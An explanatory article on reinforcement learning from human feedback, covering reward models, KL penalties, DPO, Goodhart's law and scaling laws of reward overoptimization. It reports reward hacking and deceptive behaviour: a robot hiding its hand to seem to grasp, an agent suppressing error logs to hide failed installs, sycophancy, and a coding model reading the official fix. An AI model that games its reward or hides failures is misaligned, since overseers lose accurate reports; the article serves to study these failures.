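# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as optimization against its own evaluators

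## What does training on human preferences do to a language model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people rate highly. Developers use it for qualities such as the tact of a reply or the clarity of a summary, which nobody can define with a formula but most people can judge when comparing answers. Human raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to score well on those predictions. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularized the method in its present form in 2017. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) reports that by 2023 it had become the main way of fine-tuning large language models before release, including GPT-4, Claude and Llama 2-Chat.

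Critics argue that the method trains a model to give whatever answers earn a high score, including ones that look good but are not. How far the critics are right depends on what produces the score, what it is supposed to measure, and how much training is allowed to change the model to raise the score.

### The pipeline

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, developers adjust its parameters so that it assigns high probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of writing. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, puts the training data for the larger of the model's two versions at 33 trillion tokens. The pretrained model defines a probability distribution over continuations of any prompt, which reinforcement learning researchers call a policy. It is not yet an assistant, and may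 well continue a question with four more questions, because exam papers list questions one after another.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good answers, written by people or other models, and train the model to reproduce the answers. This teaches it to follow instructions and to put answers in a usable form. Later stages depend on it because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows occasionally. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, describes a model whose search queries were all malformed, so every attempt failed the format check and the reward stayed flat. After a short round of fine-tuning on a few hundred well-formed examples, some attempts passed, with no change to the reward function.

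Written examples are expensive, though, and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to imitate. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. So developers generate two or more answers to the same prompt and ask a rater which is better. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from a public dataset, the prompt is a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater prefers the second answer. The rater may have liked the correct name, the caveat, the greater length or all of these, but the dataset records only the preference.

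The raters are also a specific group of people following specific instructions. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI selected raters for its early work on instruction-following models partly by how well they agreed with its researchers, and that about half were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals.

The reward model turns these comparisons into a number for any answer. Developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove its final layer and put in its place one that outputs a single score. To connect scores with choices they assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If answers A and B to the same prompt have scores r(A) and r(B), then

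P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Suppose that A scores 2 and B scores 1. The predicted probability that a rater picks A is then 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Fitting means adjusting the reward model's parameters so that the choices raters in fact made come out as probable as possible: each recorded choice contributes the logarithm of its predicted probability, −0.31 if the rater chose A and −1.31 if the rater chose B, and training raises the average.

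Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73% because, as Liu and colleagues stress, only differences between scores matter. A high score therefore means only that raters would probably prefer the answer to lower-scoring ones. The 73% could come from one hesitant rater or from a population in which 27% firmly disagree.

In the last step the language model generates answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each update. The objective has two terms:

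maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π0).

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, π the policy in training, and π0 the reference policy, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. The first term is the average reward. The second, the KL penalty, lowers the objective as the policy moves away from the reference. KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from π, of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π0(y|x), measured in nats. It is zero if the two policies are identical. If a policy always gave one particular answer, and the reference policy gave that answer with probability one in a thousand, the divergence would be ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats. The coefficient β sets how much each nat lowers the objective. Liu and colleagues give the usual reason for the penalty, which is that without it the policy may drift far from the fine-tuned model and exploit weaknesses of the reward model.

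This objective has a known best solution,

π*(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

which some researchers read as a Bayesian update of the reference policy. In words, the ideal outcome of RLHF is the old distribution with its weights changed. Take two answers that were equally likely before training, one of which scores higher by exactly β: afterwards it is e, or about 2.7, times as likely as the other. With a large β the model barely changes. With a small one, nearly all probability goes to the top-scoring answers, whatever the reasons for their scores. Real training runs only approximate this solution, and they can have side effects. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, recalls that in OpenAI's InstructGPT work PPO training lowered scores on some public language tests, and that mixing pretraining updates into the preference training reduced the losses without lowering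 raters' preference for the model.

### Two ways around the reinforcement-learning step

Best-of-n sampling uses the reward model without further training the policy. The system draws n answers to a prompt from the reference policy, scores them, and returns the highest-scoring one. This takes n times as much computation per prompt. The method is popular in experiments because it is simple and because its KL divergence from the reference policy has a known upper bound of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Researchers can therefore increase the selection pressure in measured steps by raising n, and observe how the quality of the answers changes.

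Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, drops both the separate reward model and the reinforcement-learning loop. It rearranges the solution above to express the reward in terms of the policy. If π is the best policy for some reward, that reward equals β · ln[π(y|x)/π0(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from another's. Putting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that developers can apply directly to the language model. For each recorded comparison, training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference policy. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, DPO and the two-stage method would arrive at the same policy. With real data they can differ, partly because DPO in its basic form never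 scores fresh answers from the model during training. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), a philosophical analysis of what raters' judgments are for, extends almost all of its argument to DPO because both methods get their judgments from the same kind of source.

### Three rewards and two errors

"Reward" can refer to several quantities in RLHF, and much confusion about the method comes from treating them as one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary preference training misleads the people who check a model's work. It separates the quantities as follows.

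| Symbol | What it is | Typical source |
|---|---|---|
| R* | True quality: what developers want, such as a correct answer | Several experts without a time limit; too expensive for large-scale use |
| R^human | Human ratings | Individual raters, usually short of time |
| R^train | The training signal | An automatic stand-in for the ratings, typically a reward model |

The total gap between the signal and the goal then splits in two:

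R^train − R* = (R^train − R^human) + (R^human − R*).

The first bracket is reward-model error, the difference between the reward model's score and what raters would say. The second is rater error, the difference between what raters say and how good the answer is. (The subtraction is schematic, since reward-model scores have no fixed zero. In practice the errors show up as wrong rankings.) If a reward model gives a top score to a rambling answer that any rater would reject, that is reward-model error, and showing the answer to a few raters would expose it. But suppose raters with three minutes each approve a fluent summary that contains an invented statistic, and the reward model correctly predicts their approval. The score is then wrong because of rater error, with no reward-model error.

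More comparisons from the same raters under the same conditions can reduce the reward model's error in predicting their judgments. They don't correct the raters' own errors about which responses are good, and a more accurate reward model reproduces those errors more faithfully. Casper and colleagues make a related distinction between problems that are tractable within RLHF and problems that are fundamental to it. They class as fundamental the problem that models can exploit the difference between what is good and what people evaluate positively.

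### Human raters, AI raters and automatic checks

Some rewards in language-model training do not derive from human preferences. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes RLHF from two related methods. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running unit tests, which are small programs that call the submitted code and inspect its output. In rubric-based training, another language model grades the answer against a list of explicit criteria and combines the grades into a score. AI raters can also replace people in paired comparisons.

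The two errors apply only partly to AI raters and unit tests. With an AI rater, the judging model's verdict replaces R^human, and the question becomes how far that verdict departs from true quality. Unit tests involve no rater and no learned score, so neither error arises in the sense defined above. But the tests can still miss a fault, and a model can sometimes pass them without doing the task. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that when NVIDIA trained a software-engineering model, it had to delete future versions of the code from the test environment and block download commands to keep the model from reading the official fix.

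### What is left for human preferences in 2026

Much of the reinforcement learning for reasoning, programming and software tool use now relies on automatic checks. *What Broke &amp; Why* reports that developers often skip preference tuning entirely for this kind of work. Developers still use preferences where no program can check the answer, especially in open conversation, but those judgments come less and less often from people hired to make them.

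The open model Olmo 3 has a "preference" training stage that is far removed from human preference. The stage still uses DPO, but *Olmo 3* (2025) presents it mainly as a way to raise capability by contrasting better answers with worse ones. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in 125,000 of the pairs, the "preferred" answer came from a large model and the "rejected" one from a much smaller model. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and 10,000 more are multi-turn conversations built from synthetic material. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with what a user says at the expense of accuracy) more than doubled after this stage. Human raters' liking for flattery cannot have directly caused that increase, so rater error is at most part of the explanation for sycophancy.

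DeepSeek went further in replacing the reward model. For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* describes dropping reward models that output only a score. Instead, the language model itself reasons about each answer before grading it against a rubric, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its grading. This requires only a small, varied set of human annotations. By DeepSeek's own assessment, the resulting scores are highly robust.

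NVIDIA has kept a distinct RLHF component throughout its Nemotron 3 family. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it trained a reward model on preference data from HelpSteer3 and a subset of user votes from a public site for comparing chatbots, plus synthetic safety data. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training with verifiable rewards as the primary stage, with RLHF added later to improve instruction-following and the general quality of interaction. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, the company trained a specialist chat model through several rounds of RLHF, then transferred its behaviour and that of other specialists into a single model. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) gives a rough indication of how much weight RLHF carries. For the Super model, the specialist trained mainly by RLHF supplied the teaching signal for 20% of prompts in the first stage of transfer and 30% in the second. The specialist's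 training used newly collected preference data, but the paper does not specify whether people or models made the judgments.

The term "RLHF" is now used more loosely. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), it means reinforcement learning against an existing open reward model, with no new human labels. The developers took prompts from HH-RLHF, a well-known set of human comparisons, but did not train on the human judgments in it. Any human judgment that shaped the run came indirectly, through the data behind the reward model.

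Companies that sell closed models disclose less. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the model's training text. This confirms that a leading commercial system is still trained on preference data, but the entry does not separate people's judgments from those of other models.

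## Why might it select for answers that only look good?

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI trained a simulated robot to grasp an object, using comparisons by human evaluators who watched its attempts on video. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that the robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators approved, and training reinforced the behavior. OpenAI dealt with this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

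Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe a failure that came from the reward model rather than from rater error. In one test, they fitted a reward model for the video game Pong using only comparisons from the beginning of training. A program made the comparisons from the true game score, so no human rater could have made a mistake. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and the agent maximized that part.

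### The argument in five steps

Critics of RLHF think that failures like these are what one should expect from the method. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The score is an imperfect measure of quality. Some answers score higher than they deserve, and others lower.
2. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, whatever the reason for their scores.
3. So, of two equally good answers, training favours the one whose score is too high.
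4. The model can produce some bad answers that, because of such errors, score higher than the best ones.
5. So, if training pushes hard enough, answers that only look good will displace answers that are good.

Training is designed to favour high scores, so when two answers are equally good, it favours the one whose scoring error is more favourable. Whether it also selects bad answers is an empirical matter. Few people would dispute that the scores are imperfect, since raters disagree with one another and reward models mispredict their ratings. The main question is whether the model can produce bad answers that outscore the best ones, because a score can contain many errors and still rank the best answer first. Two further questions are how much optimization it takes before such answers take over, which researchers have measured by deliberately over-optimizing reward models, and whether ordinary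 training moves a model that far from its pretrained behaviour.

### Why average accuracy is weak evidence

This kind of problem is familiar in computer security. Suppose a bank tests its login page with a million random passwords and all of them fail. The bank has learned very little about whether an attacker can get in, because attackers look for the one input that the designers overlooked.

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons kept out of its training data. If it predicts 90% of them correctly, that is evidence of its accuracy on outputs like the ones in the test. But as the language model trains, its outputs shift toward higher scores. An error that raises the score might affect one output in a thousand during the test and most of them by the end of training, because training makes high-scoring outputs more common.

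*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks from AI, points out that an error that looks small on tested examples may be much larger for the policies that optimization reaches, whereas a known limit on the error across all possible policies would be a guarantee. For example, suppose that score and quality are both on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the score is never wrong by more than 0.05 for any answer. Then the top-scoring answer is at most 0.1 worse than the best one, because at worst the score is 0.05 too high for the top-scoring answer and 0.05 too low for the best.

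An average error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't guarantee that high-scoring answers are good. The score could be exactly right for 95 answers in 100 and give full marks to five worthless ones. Training would then make those five some of the most likely answers.

### A model with three possible answers

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) presents a small example in which a model can give three answers to a prompt. Each answer has a true acceptability (the probability that it is acceptable to the user) and a spurious score for a feature that raters reward but that is unrelated to acceptability. The reward is 0.6 times the acceptability plus 0.4 times the spurious score.

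| Answer | Probability before training | Acceptability | Spurious score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The worst answer has the highest reward, by 0.02, yet this reward would look like a good guide in an ordinary test. Its correlation with acceptability is about 0.88 over the untrained model's outputs, and it correctly ranks about 92% of pairs of different answers drawn from that model.

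Ideal training reweights the three answers by the formula for π* given earlier, where β (Gans's λ) is the strength of the KL penalty. At β = 0.02, C goes from being about 1/24 as likely as A to about 1/9 as likely. Gans gives the acceptability before training and in the limit as β goes to zero, and the same formula gives the values in between.

| β | Probability of C | Mean reward | Mean acceptability |
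|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 1 | 2% | 0.557 | 0.753 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.02 | 10% | 0.622 | 0.850 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Toward 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

As the penalty weakens, the mean reward rises all the way down the table. Acceptability rises at first because training mostly replaces B with A. Once B has almost disappeared, the main way left to raise the reward is to replace A with C, so acceptability falls. A developer who watched only the reward would not see that acceptability had started to fall.

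Gans built the example to show that this can happen, so it is not evidence of how often it does. His general formula also shows that if the spurious score were statistically independent of acceptability among the untrained model's answers, stronger optimization would still favour more acceptable answers, though less efficiently than a perfect reward would. The example goes wrong because a bad answer has the highest spurious score. An imperfect score is therefore not enough to establish the critics' conclusion, which depends on the kind of imperfection.

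### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The general idea is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. Garrabrant introduced them in an earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, with examples from basketball.

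*Regressional* Goodhart is the effect of noise. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-foot person is probably a worse player than the best player, who may be considerably shorter. Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus random noise, and quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 4 points above average will then typically be only 2 points better than average, with the other 2 points due to noise. This happens with any inexact measure, but it is fairly harmless, because the highest-scoring answer is still the best bet. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The objection has some force for RLHF too, since this kind of noise makes high-scoring answers worse than their scores suggest but doesn't make it harmful to pursue high scores.

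*Extremal* Goodhart is more serious. It occurs when a relationship that holds over the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, this breakdown can happen because the people who chose the measure fitted too simple a relationship to ordinary cases, or because the relationship itself changes outside them. For example, raters may prefer 200-word answers to 50-word ones because the longer ones contain facts that the user needs. A reward model that has learned "longer is better" from such comparisons may give its highest score to 3,000 words of padding.

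*Goodhart Taxonomy* also gives a mathematical version, in which each point in a cloud has a score and a quality. The two tend to rise together, but no point can lie outside a large circle. The highest-scoring of ten points will probably be good, but the highest-scoring of an astronomical number lies at the very top of the circle, where quality is only average. Best-of-n sampling with a very large n would have the same problem if answers were distributed this way. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of intelligent agents, points out that extremal failures are hard to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

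In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call it a weak Goodhart's law when over-optimizing a measure does nothing for the true goal, and a strong one when it makes things worse. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Long tails, in which very large errors are not so rare, favour harmful effects. Measuring a reward model's average accuracy reveals little about the tail of its errors.

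*Causal* Goodhart arises when score and quality are correlated but raising the score does not raise the quality. Basketball players tend to be tall, but practising basketball won't make anyone taller. People who know a subject often write about it confidently, so a confident tone may be a sign that an answer is right, but training a model to sound confident doesn't give it the knowledge. *Goodhart Taxonomy* notes that this problem disappears if one only selects among existing cases. If the reference policy's confident answers are more often correct, best-of-n sampling gains some accuracy by picking them. Updating the model's parameters, however, can make it sound confident about questions on which it used to hedge.

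In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone with goals of their own exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the (possibly apocryphal) story of British officials in colonial India who offered a reward for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras and kill them for the money. The RLHF equivalent would be a model that gives highly rated answers to further its own aims. The critics' argument doesn't depend on this, because noise, extreme outputs and a misleading correlation can all raise a bad answer's score without anyone trying to exploit the measure.

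### Raters who see only part of what happened

A perfect reward model would not have stopped the robot's trick, because the evaluators preferred what they saw. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the general case, in which evaluators see only part of a system's work. This is common. For example, a user may give a chatbot's answer a thumbs up or thumbs down without opening the web pages the chatbot consulted.

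Lang and colleagues model each episode of behaviour s as having a true value G(s). The rater sees only some observations, forms beliefs about what probably happened, and judges the episode by its expected value under those beliefs, called its apparent value G_obs(s). They assume unlimited comparisons and raters whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to apparent values. If what happened fully determines the observations, the reward model learns G_obs exactly, up to a constant. The only error is then rater error, the difference between G_obs and G. Training maximizes J_obs, the average apparent value of the policy's behaviour, while developers want to maximize J, the average true value.

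The overestimation error of an episode is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. Lang and colleagues use these to define two kinds of bad behaviour, both relative to a policy that is truly optimal:

- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if raters overestimate it more, on average, and its apparent value J_obs is higher.
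- A policy shows *overjustification* if raters underestimate it less, on average, and its true value J is lower. It gives up something of real value in order to make a better impression.

Their main theorem is that if RLHF's optimal policy is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy is not optimal for RLHF, then the RLHF policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. For any policy, J_obs minus J equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The RLHF policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly optimal policy, so this difference must be larger for it. It must therefore have a higher overestimation error, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower underestimation error, which is overjustification. Lang and colleagues argue that the result also holds for DPO, since it learns from the same comparisons.

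In one example of deceptive inflation, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on its chips. The rater sees only a log. The agent can suppress error messages by adding a short piece of code to the installation command. If the CUDA installation succeeds, the log looks the same with or without the added code. If it fails, the log with the added code contains no message about CUDA, and the rater can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never attempted the installation. A rater who thinks a hidden failure is unlikely enough will, on average, reward the agent for hiding errors.

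More suspicious raters would not completely solve the problem. In a second example, the agent has to install NumPy, a Python library, and a successful installation leaves no message in the log by default. If the rater usually takes a missing message to mean that the agent skipped the installation, the agent learns to turn on verbose logging, even though the rater would prefer not to read the long log. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser going through last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

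These examples are deliberately simple, and the experiments used simulated raters. In the CUDA example, the agent switched between hiding errors and installing openly exactly where the theory predicted. The NumPy results agreed with the theory in all but four cases. The experiments confirm that the mechanism works as described, but they don't estimate how often it affects language models.

The model also suggests two possible remedies. If raters knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it, apparent and true value would agree on average, though Lang and colleagues call this unrealistic. Developers could instead account for what raters see and believe when inferring the reward. In four simulated tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. A version with this correction found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. Sometimes the comparisons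 don't contain the necessary information. For example, a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so developers can't learn from any number of comparisons how much the rater would mind the suppression.

Lang and colleagues call this behaviour deceptive because it systematically produces false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. Their definition doesn't require intent. The robot could learn to block the view without any idea of a camera or an evaluator, as long as some of its movements happened to do so and training made those movements more frequent. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) go further, arguing that AI systems with general capabilities beyond those of humans could learn to *act* deceptively to get higher reward if developers trained them like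 today's most capable models. The five-step argument does not depend on that prediction.

### Systematic errors and perfect maximization

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his pessimism about AI alignment, draws the most extreme conclusion from raters' errors. In item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, he writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A system that learns faithfully from their feedback therefore learns the errors along with the preferences. He writes that a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximized the rewards assigned by its human operators would kill them. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* quotes and questions this item.

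Raters' errors do more harm because they are regular. Random errors tend to cancel out. Neural networks can learn to recognize handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is still slightly more common than any particular wrong one. More data similarly helps when some raters click at random. But if most raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, the wrong answer is the most common label, and more data from the same raters won't help.

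This part of item 20 is plausible and doesn't assume very powerful AI. The claim that the operators would die needs considerably more assumptions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a further argument is needed to get from the failure of a proxy to an existential catastrophe. Yudkowsky's claim is about perfect maximization, which an actual RLHF run with a KL penalty doesn't come close to. The argument also needs a system able to bring about the extreme situations in which human approval and human survival diverge, and a chatbot that pads its answers is nowhere near able to do that, even though its proxy has already failed.

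Yudkowsky writes that none of the difficulties on his list would be impossible to overcome with a hundred years and unlimited retries. He worries that in practice people will have to solve them on the first critical try. OpenAI could retry with its robot. People noticed the trick, added the white lines and trained it again.

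## How much is lost when a reward model is optimized too hard?

To measure the loss, researchers need scores they can treat as the truth from many stages of optimization. Human judgments are too expensive because the differences between stages are small and take many comparisons to detect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by using a large reward model in place of human raters. Several later studies copy their design.

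The stand-in, which the researchers call the gold reward model, was a 6-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT. They used it to score pairs of answers and always labeled the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. This produced 100,000 artificial comparisons, a tenth of which they set aside for testing. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

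The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization.

### Two curves

The gold score followed a simple formula for each method, once the researchers plotted it against the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. With d = √KL, the formulas are

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

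R is the average gain in gold reward over the initial policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at the start, and β sets how soon losses offset the gains.

The gain peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β). It falls back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the gain peaks at β · exp(α/β − 1) when d = exp(α/β − 1). It falls back to zero at e times that distance, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

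Some invented values show what the best-of-n curve looks like in practice. Suppose that α = 0.8 and β = 0.2.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.72 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.53 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few samples, and going somewhat past the peak loses little of it. A developer who samples 1,000 answers per prompt instead of 150 loses about 5% of the gain. Losing all of it would take about 24 million answers per prompt, because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples. The divergence can grow much faster in reinforcement learning. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling the number of steps roughly doubled d.

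Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling both to raise the gold score and to lower it again, so it didn't do more damage per nat. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

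Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The formula then predicted the gold scores well in a new experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning has weaker support because they chose it after trying several forms on their data. It also implies an infinitely steep improvement at d = 0, where they say it probably doesn't hold.

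Neither formula can hold under extreme optimization, because both imply that the loss grows without limit. A policy that always gives the answer the proxy scores highest cannot be optimized any further against that proxy, and that answer has a finite gold score. The curves are best read as describing only the range in which the researchers measured them.

### Reward-model size, data and policy size

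Larger reward models were more robust to optimization. Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, and varied only the size of the proxy. For reinforcement learning, the same α fit every size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. A small change in β matters a good deal because β appears in an exponent. In another invented example, if α is 1 and β falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from about 7 nats to about 20, and the gain at the peak rises by about a third. Because the coefficients changed smoothly, a developer could in principle use small reward models to predict how far it is safe to optimize against a large one.

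More comparisons also led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization, once there were more than about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance. The gold score didn't change when the researchers trained for four passes over the same data instead of one, but a single pass over four times as many comparisons gave a substantially better result. Gao and colleagues could not find as clean a formula for the effect of data as for reward-model size.

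They also asked whether a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons can alone predict how well it withstands optimization, regardless of the mix of model size and data behind it. They found weak evidence that it can. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution. It surveys work on reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score. These models did better than answer-only versions on validation tasks, but the advantage shrank, and often reversed, once developers trained policies against them.

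Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters optimized against the same proxy reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and had less to gain, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is the most surprising of the results, because one might expect a more capable policy to find the reward model's mistakes sooner. The pattern was similar with a much larger proxy.

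If this held in general, exploitation would not get worse as models improve. But two sizes are weak evidence of a trend, and both models are small and weak by current standards. Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to be capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model, and they warn that their curves may not hold for models that are. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) collects conflicting findings on whether exploitation gets worse as models become larger or more capable. In some other reinforcement-learning environments, more capable agents often reached a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than less capable ones. With DPO and similar methods, however, the larger models overoptimized less.

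### Why random noise is not enough

An obvious explanation for the falling gold score is regressional Goodhart, the effect of random noise in the proxy. Gao and colleagues show that this can't be the whole story. If a proxy score s is the sum of the gold reward X and an independent error Z, and both follow normal distributions, the expected gold reward of an answer with score s is

E[X | s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(Z)].

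The fraction at the end is the share of each extra point of score that reflects real quality. It was one half in the earlier example, where quality and noise had equal variance, and it gets smaller as the proxy gets noisier. But it never becomes negative, so the expected gold reward always rises with the score. (Gao and colleagues prove an approximate version for errors that are small and bounded but not normal.)

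Independent errors with long tails can do somewhat more damage. The highest scores then come mostly from enormous errors, and the quality of the top answers may drift back towards the average. Even so, it can't drop below the untrained model's average, because optimization still favours better answers when errors are independent of quality, as Gans's formula showed earlier. A policy can end up worse than it started only if the errors depend on quality.

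Gans's three-answer example had errors of this sort, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a similar example with five possible outputs. As n grows, best-of-n sampling raises true reward from about 0.31 to about 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10.

Gao and colleagues suspect that the fall in their experiments is mainly extremal Goodhart, in which optimization moves the policy towards answers unlike those used to train the proxy. They attribute most of the β term to this effect, and interpret the α term as how much of the proxy's improvement is due to ordinary noise. This fits their finding that larger reward models have a smaller β, since larger models should generalize better. However, the experiment doesn't separate the two causes, so this remains an interpretation.

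### The same shape without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO, which skips the reward model, also avoids overoptimization. They also tested two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use the same comparisons with different loss functions. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with seven strengths of the KL constraint. The gold score was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

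The win rate again rose and then fell as the models moved further from the reference policy. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the points well, but so did a quadratic in d, which has the same form as their best-of-n formula, so the fits give no reason to prefer either formula. With a loose constraint, models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

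The damage varied widely between models and methods, as did how far a model could be optimized before quality began to fall. The 1-billion-parameter model showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to it, and showed little or none when the researchers trained it with IPO. Some runs never reach the point where quality falls, so the measurements to date don't support Wang and colleagues' description of the eventual fall as "a structural guarantee".

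Overoptimization appears even when there is no reward model to exploit, which Rafailov and colleagues attribute to the small number of comparisons relative to the number of possible answers. The DPO loss depends only on the answers in the dataset, so it doesn't directly determine where the remaining probability goes. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and the reference policy makes the first two equally likely. One rater preferred the first answer to the second, another preferred the second to the first, and nobody judged the third. A policy that gives the first two answers a probability of 50% each has the lowest possible loss. But so does a policy that gives them 1% each and the third 98%, because the loss depends only on the first two answers' probabilities relative to each other. In a small simulated task, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods moved substantial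 probability to sequences missing from the data.

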